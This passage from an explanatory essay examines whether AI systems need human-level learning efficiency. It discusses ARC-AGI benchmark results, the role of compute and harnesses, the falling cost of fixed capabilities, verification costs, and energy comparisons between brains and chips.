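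Search works here because the examples act as a verifier. A program that fails to turn an example input into the matching output is wrong, and a computer can discard it at once. But a program can fit two or three examples and still follow the wrong rule.

In 2024, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt combined this kind of search with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model that solved only 5% of the puzzles when asked for an answer directly. Greenblatt had it write 2,048 Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model debug the most promising failures. He scored 43%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Each doubling of the number of programs raised the score by roughly the same amount.

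Chollet and colleagues estimated that this approach would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. The number of programs would have to double nearly 16 more times, with each doubling adding about 2.7 percentage points. They concluded that a score alone no longer describes a method, since any search can score higher with more compute, and that researchers should report the budget with the score.

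In the 2024 contest, a better method also seems to have made up for a roughly 1,000-fold difference in compute. The best score was 55.5% on a leaderboard that allowed about $10 of compute per entry, and 53.6% on one that allowed up to $10,000. The leading low-budget teams used test-time training, which means briefly training the model on variations of a puzzle's own examples before it answers. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards used different puzzles.

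Some very small systems also do surprisingly well by training on individual puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues report that CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A system can therefore learn some new rules from a few examples without first training on a large part of the web.

### The dispute over o3

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model, which reasons at length before answering. The first two rows below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the others from Vahdati and colleagues. All the results are for ARC-AGI-1.

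| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |

The o3 costs are estimates, because OpenAI later released a different version of the model. ARC Prize has changed the price it assumes twice.

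Ord argued that the result was less impressive than it looked. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he compared the first estimate of o3's cost, about $3,000 per puzzle, with the roughly $3 it would cost to have an untrained person solve one. He also pointed out that nobody had tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, at the same cost, so the chart of their scores couldn't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from spending more on each puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles.

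In a later thread, Ord (2025) calculated that the larger run wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly as many as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. His ten-year-old could solve one in about four minutes. He called this "not how intelligence solves the puzzle". (The thread's figure of $30,000 per puzzle relied on a temporary price that ARC Prize later lowered.)

One reply is that the number of attempts alone can't explain the result, because GPT-3 would have failed however many it made. The test accepts only two answers, so o3 had to choose two from its 1,024 attempts. OpenAI didn't disclose how o3 did this, but a vote among the attempts would not have helped a model that almost never found the rule.

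ARC Prize similarly claimed that no one could have got these results from GPT-4 by adding compute. That is convincing for direct answers, but less so for program search. ARC Prize estimated that GPT-4o could reach 85% for a few million dollars, while the larger o3 run cost $456,000. If that extrapolation holds, o3 made the result several times cheaper rather than possible for the first time. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released was weaker on these puzzles, scoring 53% at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize.

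Ord was right that the scores gave a misleading picture of how fast models were improving. His objection is weaker as an argument against substituting compute for efficiency, because the extra attempts raised the score by 12 points on puzzles OpenAI had not seen. The objection does show that extra attempts were a very expensive way to match people.

### Why the puzzles became cheap

Forethought published Ord's estimate that costs would fall about fourfold each year, so o3's result would take roughly five years to become as cheap as a person's. By February 2026, 14 months after the o3 test, Opus 4.6 had scored higher than o3 at $1.88 per puzzle, less than the $3 Ord gave as the cost of a person.

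Vahdati and colleagues warn that the 390-fold fall in cost from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro largely reflects fewer parallel attempts. The o3 preview cost only $26 per puzzle with six attempts instead of 1,024, so much of the saving was available from the start to anyone willing to accept a lower score. That cheaper run is a fairer baseline for newer models. Opus 4.6 cost about a fourteenth as much and scored 17 points higher, so fewer attempts can't be the whole explanation, and the model must also be getting more out of each one.

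It is harder to tell what made the attempts better. *ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's view that companies had, deliberately or not, trained their models on a dense sample of this kind of puzzle. Because a computer can check the solutions, a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles and then train it on its correct solutions. As evidence for its view, ARC Prize quotes Google's Gemini 3 using the benchmark's usual colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

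If this explanation is right, companies moved much of the compute from inference to training and gained skill at the puzzles in the way Chollet had warned about. The puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes each. At first, most systems scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, but Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

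### A game without instructions

ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with games in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few buttons. In some games, the player can also click on a cell. Nobody explains what the buttons do or how to win. Of the 135 games, 25 are public.

One public game, cd82, shows a bucket and, in a corner, a target picture. One button turns the bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover this, then turn the bucket the right way before each dip to copy the target. Eight of the 11 people who tried it finished all six levels.

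ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how early models failed. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that one button turned the bucket and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger, then wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Sometimes a model finished the first level by luck and carried its wrong theory into the second. On the private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

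Part of the difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five text versions. These versions could not reproduce all the spatial reasoning, so they may have been easier in other ways. But the result makes it risky to treat the early scores as a measure of learning ability alone.

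### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The score for a completed level is

(baseline moves / system's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system that takes fewer moves than the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a cap, but no game counts for more than 100%. Later levels have more weight, so a system that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a system on any level after five times the median human number of moves.

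Because computation between moves doesn't count against the score, a system that works out the rules can test thousands of plans internally and play only the best one. Blind trial and error inside the game scores almost nothing. ARC Prize also tried to rule out luck by rejecting levels that random play solves more than once in 10,000 tries.

The baseline is now the median number of moves among people who finished the level. At launch it was the second-best player's number of moves, and the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could set too strict a standard. Under the revised rules, the best launch score was 0.50%, for Opus 4.6.

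ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, the number who finished ranged from two of 14 to ten of ten. ARC Prize's counts add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. Since the baseline leaves out people who failed a level, matching it is harder than matching a typical person. But participants earned a bonus for finishing a game and nothing for saving moves, so they may have used more moves than they needed.

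### From 0.5% to 99.9%

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the best official score to 7.8%, and by July 2026 Opus 5 had raised it to 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, supplies everything needed to solve the game, but the model has to write down anything it will need for later moves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories so they still fit in the input.

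The table gives the score and total cost of each Astra run on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
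| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, more reasoning per move mostly lowered the total cost. Maximum effort cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored 27 points higher, although low effort scored worse than no reasoning. A likely reason for the savings is that each move requires running the model again, so a shorter solution costs less. A system that never works out the rules also keeps making moves until it reaches the limit.

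Changing what Astra could remember mattered more than changing how much it reasoned. It scored higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Across games and effort settings that Astra solved with both, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. The Standard harness may have made the model use compute to work out things it had already worked out.

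GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of the game cd82 once it could keep its reasoning and compact its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with those settings. OpenAI's "tripled" seems to compare this with a starting score of 13.3% on the public games rather than the model's official 7.8%.

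### Which harnesses are fair?

A specialised harness can raise scores much further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85.1% on the public games with NVIDIA's software. In most of the games, the agents wrote and saved a program that modelled the rules. In one game, an agent checked its program against 20 recorded screens partway through a 42-move plan. It then finished all six levels with nearly the highest possible score.

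ARC Prize leaves such results off its official leaderboard because people may have built their knowledge of the games into the software. It hired researchers to write general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With one harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. The Provider Adapter is fair by that standard.

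The Standard harness is still the better guide for comparing models. On it, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Many reports compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that those two scores came from different harnesses. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what customers can get done, because they can use its features too.

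### Fewer moves, but a larger bill

At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. It now thinks that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once the model understands the game.

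Astra also did a lot of computation between moves, which did not count against it. It recorded objects, positions and planned moves in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test with a third harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened on screen. People in the study had no such tools.

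The costs per game still favour people:

$26,098 ÷ 55 ≈ $475 on the Standard harness

$18,817 ÷ 55 ≈ $342 on the Provider Adapter

ARC Prize paid participants $115 per session, or about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra's better run cost about 27 times as much per attempted game. If people finish 42% of the games they attempt, as they did on the public ones, each finished game costs $12.78 ÷ 0.42 + $5, or about $35, and Astra costs about ten times as much per finished game. The ratio is perhaps lower on the harder private games, which fewer people may finish.

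### What the two views can claim

Results on ARC-AGI-1 support the substitution view well. o3 scored higher when given more attempts, and later systems matched that score for less than a person would charge. Those systems probably benefited from training on similar puzzles, so their results are better evidence that companies can buy skill at a known kind of task than the ability to learn new kinds.

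ARC-AGI-3 can't show that a system needs human action efficiency to finish the games, because its score counts efficiency as part of success. A system that finished every level in three times the baseline number of moves would score only 11%. Supporters of the requirement view can point out that no model scored well until it could learn a game in about as few moves as a person, but the scoring rule partly guarantees this.

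Astra's result is stronger evidence against a broad version of the requirement view, which holds that a system must match people on every kind of efficiency. Astra needed less experience of each new game than people did, but it cost at least several times as much to run. If OpenAI trained it on anything like as much text as other leading models use, it also started with far more data than people do. Inefficient training can apparently produce a system that learns some new tasks efficiently.

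The games may not have been entirely new to Astra. The Decoder raises this doubt about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained on similar games without seeing the private ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra came out after Opus 5, so it could have had the same advantage. ARC Prize tried to limit this advantage by making the private games differ from the public ones, but practice on the general format could still have helped.

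ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A player who has worked out the rules can therefore plan far ahead with certainty, which is rarely possible in a negotiation or a new business.

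## What human-quality output costs in money and energy

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people did, but each finished game cost about ten times as much. Whether a gap like that lasts depends partly on how the cost is split between training and inference, because users share only the cost of training.

### Training is shared and inference is not

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model to write insurance reports. Running the model costs $2 per report, and a person charges $60. If the company sells n reports, each one costs

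$1 billion / n + $2

| Reports sold | Share of training | Total cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $1,002 |
| 10 million | $100 | $102 |
| 100 million | $10 | $12 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $3 |

The model becomes cheaper than the person after about 17 million reports. If it cost $80 per report to run instead of $2, it would never become cheaper. Inefficient training is therefore a problem mainly for rare work, whereas inefficient inference matters however often the work is done.

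Developers also replace each model after a limited time. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI found that the cost of training leading language models has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If the company's next model costs 3.5 times as much to train and is used for the same length of time, it has to write 3.5 times as many reports to keep the training cost per report the same. So far, developers have been willing to spend in expectation of that kind of growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, though this covers more than training.

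### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can do by timing skilled people on them. Most of the tasks involve software. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. These horizons have grown exponentially for years, but the headline figures don't include the cost of the models' work.

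In December 2025, Ord tried to fill this gap in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* using a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending on tokens. He divided the cost of a task at a given horizon by the length of that horizon. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes.

The person on the chart costs about $120 an hour for tasks of any length, but the models' hourly costs depend heavily on the task. Each model's hourly cost is lowest at the point beyond which its horizon grows more slowly than spending. At that point, Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40. Beyond that point, hourly costs rise steeply. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as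 much. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt, compared with $180 for a person. Since half of those attempts fail, each success cost about $1,050.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their cheapest points. If that continued, METR's trend would show what is possible regardless of cost, and affordable systems would fall further behind it.

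He cautioned that the chart covers few models and that some of them didn't submit answers until the last moment, which distorts the ends of their curves. METR had also estimated OpenAI's prices from those of the earlier o1 model, so the true costs for o3 and GPT-5 may be several times lower. He called the evidence moderate at the time, but later, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he described it as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

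Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that AI has not become more expensive relative to human labour at each model's 50% horizon, and that horizons grow almost as fast when spending is tightly capped. This contradicts Ord's finding, because his hourly cost is also a comparison with human labour. His chart covered few models and used doubtful prices, so it is weak evidence against Redwood's result.

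### Bigger tasks or more spending per task

Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that the cost of using a model can rise for two reasons. The model may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may cost more to do a task of the same size. Only the second makes AI less competitive with people, and that increase can't go on for long once the model costs as much as a person.

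Epoch AI agrees with Greenblatt that a high initial cost has to be compared with the cost of a person. It also objects that Ord's chart can't show how the cost of an ability changes after a model first achieves it, because every model in his analysis was among the best available when it came out. Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. The savings come from smaller models, shorter reasoning, cheaper chips and more efficient software. At the fastest of these rates, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

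An invented example shows how all these claims can be true at once. A person costs $120 an hour throughout.

| | Last year's best model | This year's cheap model | This year's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task it can do | 1 hour | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Cost of that task | $10 | $1 | $80 |
| Cost per human hour | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| Share of a person's cost | 8% | 0.8% | 8% |

The cost of the best available AI performance has risen eightfold, but its cost relative to a person's has stayed the same. Last year's level of ability now costs a tenth as much. AI can therefore appear to be getting more expensive, staying level or getting cheaper if only one of these changes is quoted.

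Ord's concern still applies in a weaker form. If a new ability first appears at ten times the cost of a person and then becomes five to ten times cheaper each year, it takes 12 to 17 months to match the person's cost. A forecaster who wants to know when companies will use the ability should add that delay to the expected date of its first demonstration.

Comparing everything with an hourly wage assumes that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which a commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* doubts. A customer might pay far more for a finished two-month project than for hundreds of unrelated one-hour jobs. In that case, a model whose hourly cost rises with task length could still be worth paying for.

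### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 13 each year. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, describes the method. The researchers, Luke Emberson and David Roodman, took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, taking into account both the price per token and the number of tokens it used.

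One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, o3 answered about 81% correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop.

Costs fall fastest when an ability is new. The cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates divide the cost by about 75 and 5. The first company to reach a new level may be able to charge extra until its competitors catch up, in which case some of the early fall would come from shrinking profit margins rather than more efficient models. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

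The researchers' main cautions, also reported by Pplware, are that developers may train models specifically for these tests and that a good score is not the same as useful work. They add that few customers switch to the cheapest model every time a new one comes out, so most save less than the figures show.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, had already tried to separate the causes. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. At a fixed score, the cost of GPQA Diamond fell about 5.3 times a year. The researchers estimated the part due to competition by comparing all models with open-weight ones, which any company can run and which therefore leave less room for profit. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices:

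5.3 ≈ 3.2 (better models and software) × 1.4 (cheaper hardware) × 1.2 (competition)

The 90% interval for the first factor runs from about 1.5 to 6.8, so the split is rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this factor is close to the rate at which pretraining becomes more efficient. The hardware factor is consistent with a later Epoch AI (2026) estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Most of the fall therefore comes from AI systems needing less computation for the same result, and this greater efficiency has made the substitution view easier to satisfy.

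By contrast, the cost of running whichever model had the record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Spending made much less difference on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. A model that cost $0.10 to run on AIME did about as well as a $1.00 model from three months earlier. The AIME and SWE-bench results fit Redwood's finding that spending caps hardly slow progress, while the GPQA result fits Ord's concern. But the SWE-bench data has only 13 price points, so the cost of a fixed score could be anywhere from not falling at all to falling about 32-fold a year.

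### Price per token and price per task

AI companies publish prices per token, but the cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If the price of a token halves and a new model uses three times as many tokens on a job, the job costs 50% more.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how token prices change when capability is held constant, by matching 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by about 7% a year. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, because new models were better than old ones at similar prices. The 40% estimate ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on which benchmarks go into the scale and how the calculation treats errors in the scale.

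Zhu's fall of 40% a year is far slower than Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, which is a 92% drop. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest one that reaches a given score. Zhu's measure also leaves out any savings from using fewer tokens.

The first version of Zhu's paper also reported a price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November 2026. The revised estimates are all compatible with either a rise or a fall in that price. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also covers only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest at some score in Epoch AI's study. The data therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 13-fold figure.

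Prices per task also vary widely at any one time. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports the cost of having AI agents answer questions about data, at list prices from October 2026. The average task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with a GLM model, a difference of about 150 times. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model.

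### The cost of an acceptable result

None of these prices includes the cost of finding out whether the work is any good. Suppose an attempt costs a dollars, checking it costs c dollars, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the checker makes no mistakes and failed attempts can be repeated, an acceptable result costs on average

(a + c) / p

Suppose a person does a job for $120. A model's attempt at the same job costs $5, and someone who earns $120 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it, which costs $30.

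| Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Cost of an acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25% | $140 |
| $5 | 50% | $70 |
| $0.50 | 50% | $61 |
| $5 | 90% | $39 |

Making the model ten times cheaper saves $9, while raising its success rate from 50% to 90% saves $31. At a 25% success rate, having the person do the job is cheaper. Cheap attempts are much more valuable when a computer can check the work for almost nothing.

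Benchmark prices can therefore fall while AI still can't do some work to a professional standard. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The price of an attempt at such a task doesn't include the time a person spends correcting or redoing the work.

### Energy, and where to draw the boundary

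The brain runs on about 20 watts, so over an eight-hour working day it uses

20 watts × 8 hours = 160 watt-hours = 0.16 kilowatt-hours (kWh)

At 15 cents per kWh, that much electricity would cost about 2 cents.

*Photons = Tokens* cites estimates from 2025 that a language model uses 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours for each token it writes, depending on its size. The brain's 160 watt-hours would therefore be enough to generate 80,000 to 1.6 million tokens.

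A model that answers directly can use less energy than the brain of a person typing the same text. Writing 500 tokens, or about 375 words, takes the model between 0.05 and 1 watt-hour. A person typing 40 words a minute would need more than nine minutes, during which the brain uses about 3 watt-hours.

The comparison reverses when the model makes many attempts. The system that won gold at the 2026 mathematical olympiad generated 2.31 billion tokens, which at these rates would take between 231 and 4,620 kWh. A student's brain uses 0.18 kWh in the nine hours of the contest, so the system would have used about 1,300 to 26,000 times as much. Even at the top of that range, the electricity would cost about $700.

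These figures leave out a lot of energy on both sides. A person's whole body uses roughly 100 watts, day and night, and the person spent some 20 years growing up before starting work. The figures also exclude the energy used to train the model. *Photons = Tokens* reports an estimate that inference took 60% to 70% of the electricity used for AI in 2024. If the rest went to training, including it multiplies the average energy per token by 1.4 to 1.7.

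Suppose a model writes one million tokens to do a job that takes a person a day. In the table, the person's total includes the energy of 20 years of growing up, spread over a career of 9,200 working days. The model's total includes an assumed 20% increase for making the chips and buildings.

| What the count includes | Person (kWh) | Model (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| The brain at work, or running the model | 0.16 | 0.1–2 |
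| The whole body at work, or training as well | 0.8 | 0.14–3.3 |
| The body all day and a share of growing up, or chips and buildings as well | 4.3 | 0.17–4 |

The model may use up to 12 times as much energy as the person in the first row, but it uses less in the last. Mixing rows would give more extreme figures. Comparing the brain alone with everything in the model's last row would show AI using 25 times as much energy, while comparing the model's first row with everything in the person's last row would show people using 43 times as much.

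The right boundary depends on the question. The first row is suitable for comparing how efficiently a brain and a chip process information. A company deciding whether to buy the model can ignore the worker's metabolism, because people use that energy whether or not a machine does their job. The model's electricity then adds to total energy use, minus any energy saved on office lighting, heating and commuting.

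### How much calculation a brain does

Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can, given the right software. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One estimates the calculation needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Another starts with the computation existing programs use to roughly imitate part of the brain, such as part of the visual system, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.

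Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus. The estimate also leaves out memory and data transfer speed, which often limit computers more than arithmetic does.

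An H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision AI models use and draws about 700 watts. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, one chip does enough arithmetic to match a brain but uses about 35 times as much power. If matching a brain takes only 10¹³ operations a second, chips this efficient would need 7 watts, less than the brain uses. At 10¹⁷, they would need 70,000 watts, 3,500 times as much as the brain. We therefore don't yet know whether chips or brains do more useful calculation per unit of energy.

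The same estimate can be roughly compared with training. Growing up and learning a profession takes about thirty years, or a billion seconds. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, with a plausible range of 10²² to 10²⁶. Training the 50-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it may need no more computation than a brain does over those thirty years, even though the model is trained on far more text than a person reads. However, Carlsmith's figure estimates how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, rather than how much the brain actually performs.

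### Does energy limit what AI can do?

For a single system, energy is rarely the main obstacle. The $120 that buys an hour of a software engineer's time would also buy 800 kWh of electricity at 15 cents per kWh. A system could use 40,000 times as much power as a human brain for that hour before its electricity cost as much as the engineer. The chips usually cost more than their electricity.

A system that draws 1,000 times as much power as a brain uses 20 kilowatts, or $3 worth of electricity an hour. A hundred million of them would need 2 trillion watts, more than half of the world's average electricity output. A company can easily afford this for its hardest problems, but an economy could not run most of its office work this way without building an enormous number of power stations. Greater efficiency may not reduce total electricity use. *Photons = Tokens* argues that each tenfold fall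 in the cost of inference has increased use more than tenfold, so electricity consumption keeps rising.

Energy can directly limit a machine that has to carry its own computer. A drone that loses its radio link can't use a data centre, and every extra watt its computer draws shortens its flight. The human brain has to work within a similar limit, which may be one reason it evolved to use so little energy.

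Energy can also limit capability when a system relies on search, because the energy needed per answer doubles each time the chance of success halves. If one attempt uses 1 kWh and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, an answer takes 1,000 kWh on average, or about $150 of electricity. If it succeeds once in 2⁴⁵ tries, an answer takes 35 trillion kWh, more than the world generates in a year. Chips that used a thousandth of the energy would offset only about ten of those 45 doublings, so better guidance of the search would have to offset the rest.

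## Work that requires learning something new

Better guidance for a search comes mostly from training, and training requires something to practise on. Supporters of the substitution view think this is rarely a problem for paid work. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most valuable tasks recur.
2. A system can practise recurring tasks in training.
3. Software or people can score the practice.
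4. One costly training run serves every customer.
5. So a system can do most valuable work without learning as efficiently as a person.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts this for the common tasks of white-collar jobs and cites the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue as evidence. He has doubts about jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, even software engineering, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

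### Three jobs

Routine accounting suits the argument well. Millions of firms do much the same work every month, matching payments to invoices and assigning expenses to accounts. Old records provide practice cases with known answers. Some of the scoring is automatic because the two sides of a ledger have to balance, but this check misses expenses assigned to the wrong account, such as a laptop recorded as travel. Each client has its own conventions, but the model can usually infer them from a few past entries in its input. A new tax rule has no past examples, but a developer can use its text to create thousands of invented cases, train a system on them, and sell it to everyone the rule affects.

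Maintaining an unfamiliar codebase (a program's source code) for a year is a harder case. A model that has practised fixing bugs on thousands of other projects can't have practised the peculiarities of this one, such as a billing module that rounds down because one large customer's software depends on it. An engineer picks up hundreds of such facts over the year. The company could train a model on its own history, since each old repair is a practice problem with a known solution, but it would have to pay the full cost itself.

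Tests can score a code repair within minutes, but they don't show whether it will make the code harder to change next year. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench repairs that automatic graders accept.

Founding a new line of research fits the argument worst. Reading papers, writing code and analysing data are recurring tasks, but the central question is new by definition. A model could practise on past discoveries, but it has probably read how they turned out. It may also take years to find out whether a question was worth pursuing. The economics are more favourable, because someone has to make a discovery only once for everybody to use it. A company could therefore afford many failed attempts if it could recognise the successful one.

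The argument therefore holds for accounting and much of software maintenance, but not for the most original part of research. As Patel says, how much paid work resembles each of these is more a question about jobs than about AI.

### Does sample efficiency matter?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that worrying about sample efficiency misdirects the field. He compares it to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of making the most of your strengths. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but he thinks reproducing it might take $100 trillion of research, while present methods are sure to produce transformative systems. Patel replied that studying the differences between people and models still shows what researchers must solve before AGI. Both can be right, since Lambert's advice is about what to build next, and a company could profit from following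 it even if its systems never learned some kinds of human work.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds a strong form of the requirement view. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data, so a system that has learned many skills inefficiently doesn't have it. In Bouchard's view, more data and compute can't close the gap, because the data for much work doesn't exist. For example, privacy makes recordings of psychotherapy sessions so scarce that even human students struggle to get them. Jobs also change, and a system that needs thousands of examples of each new way of working will always be behind. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000.

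Bouchard claimed in support that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any scientific field. That is no longer true, because models have now proved open results in mathematics. The argument about changing jobs doesn't depend on this claim, but it does assume that systems will keep needing thousands of examples for each change. A trained model can sometimes learn a new procedure from one example.

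Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that present methods lack something fundamental, but he thinks a far more efficient algorithm exists and hasn't been found yet. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a system with human ability and speed, and even to train it from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on how much calculation he thinks the brain does, and less on sample efficiency. If he is right, buying more compute for present methods may cost far more than using a better method, but that wouldn't show that extra compute can't work.

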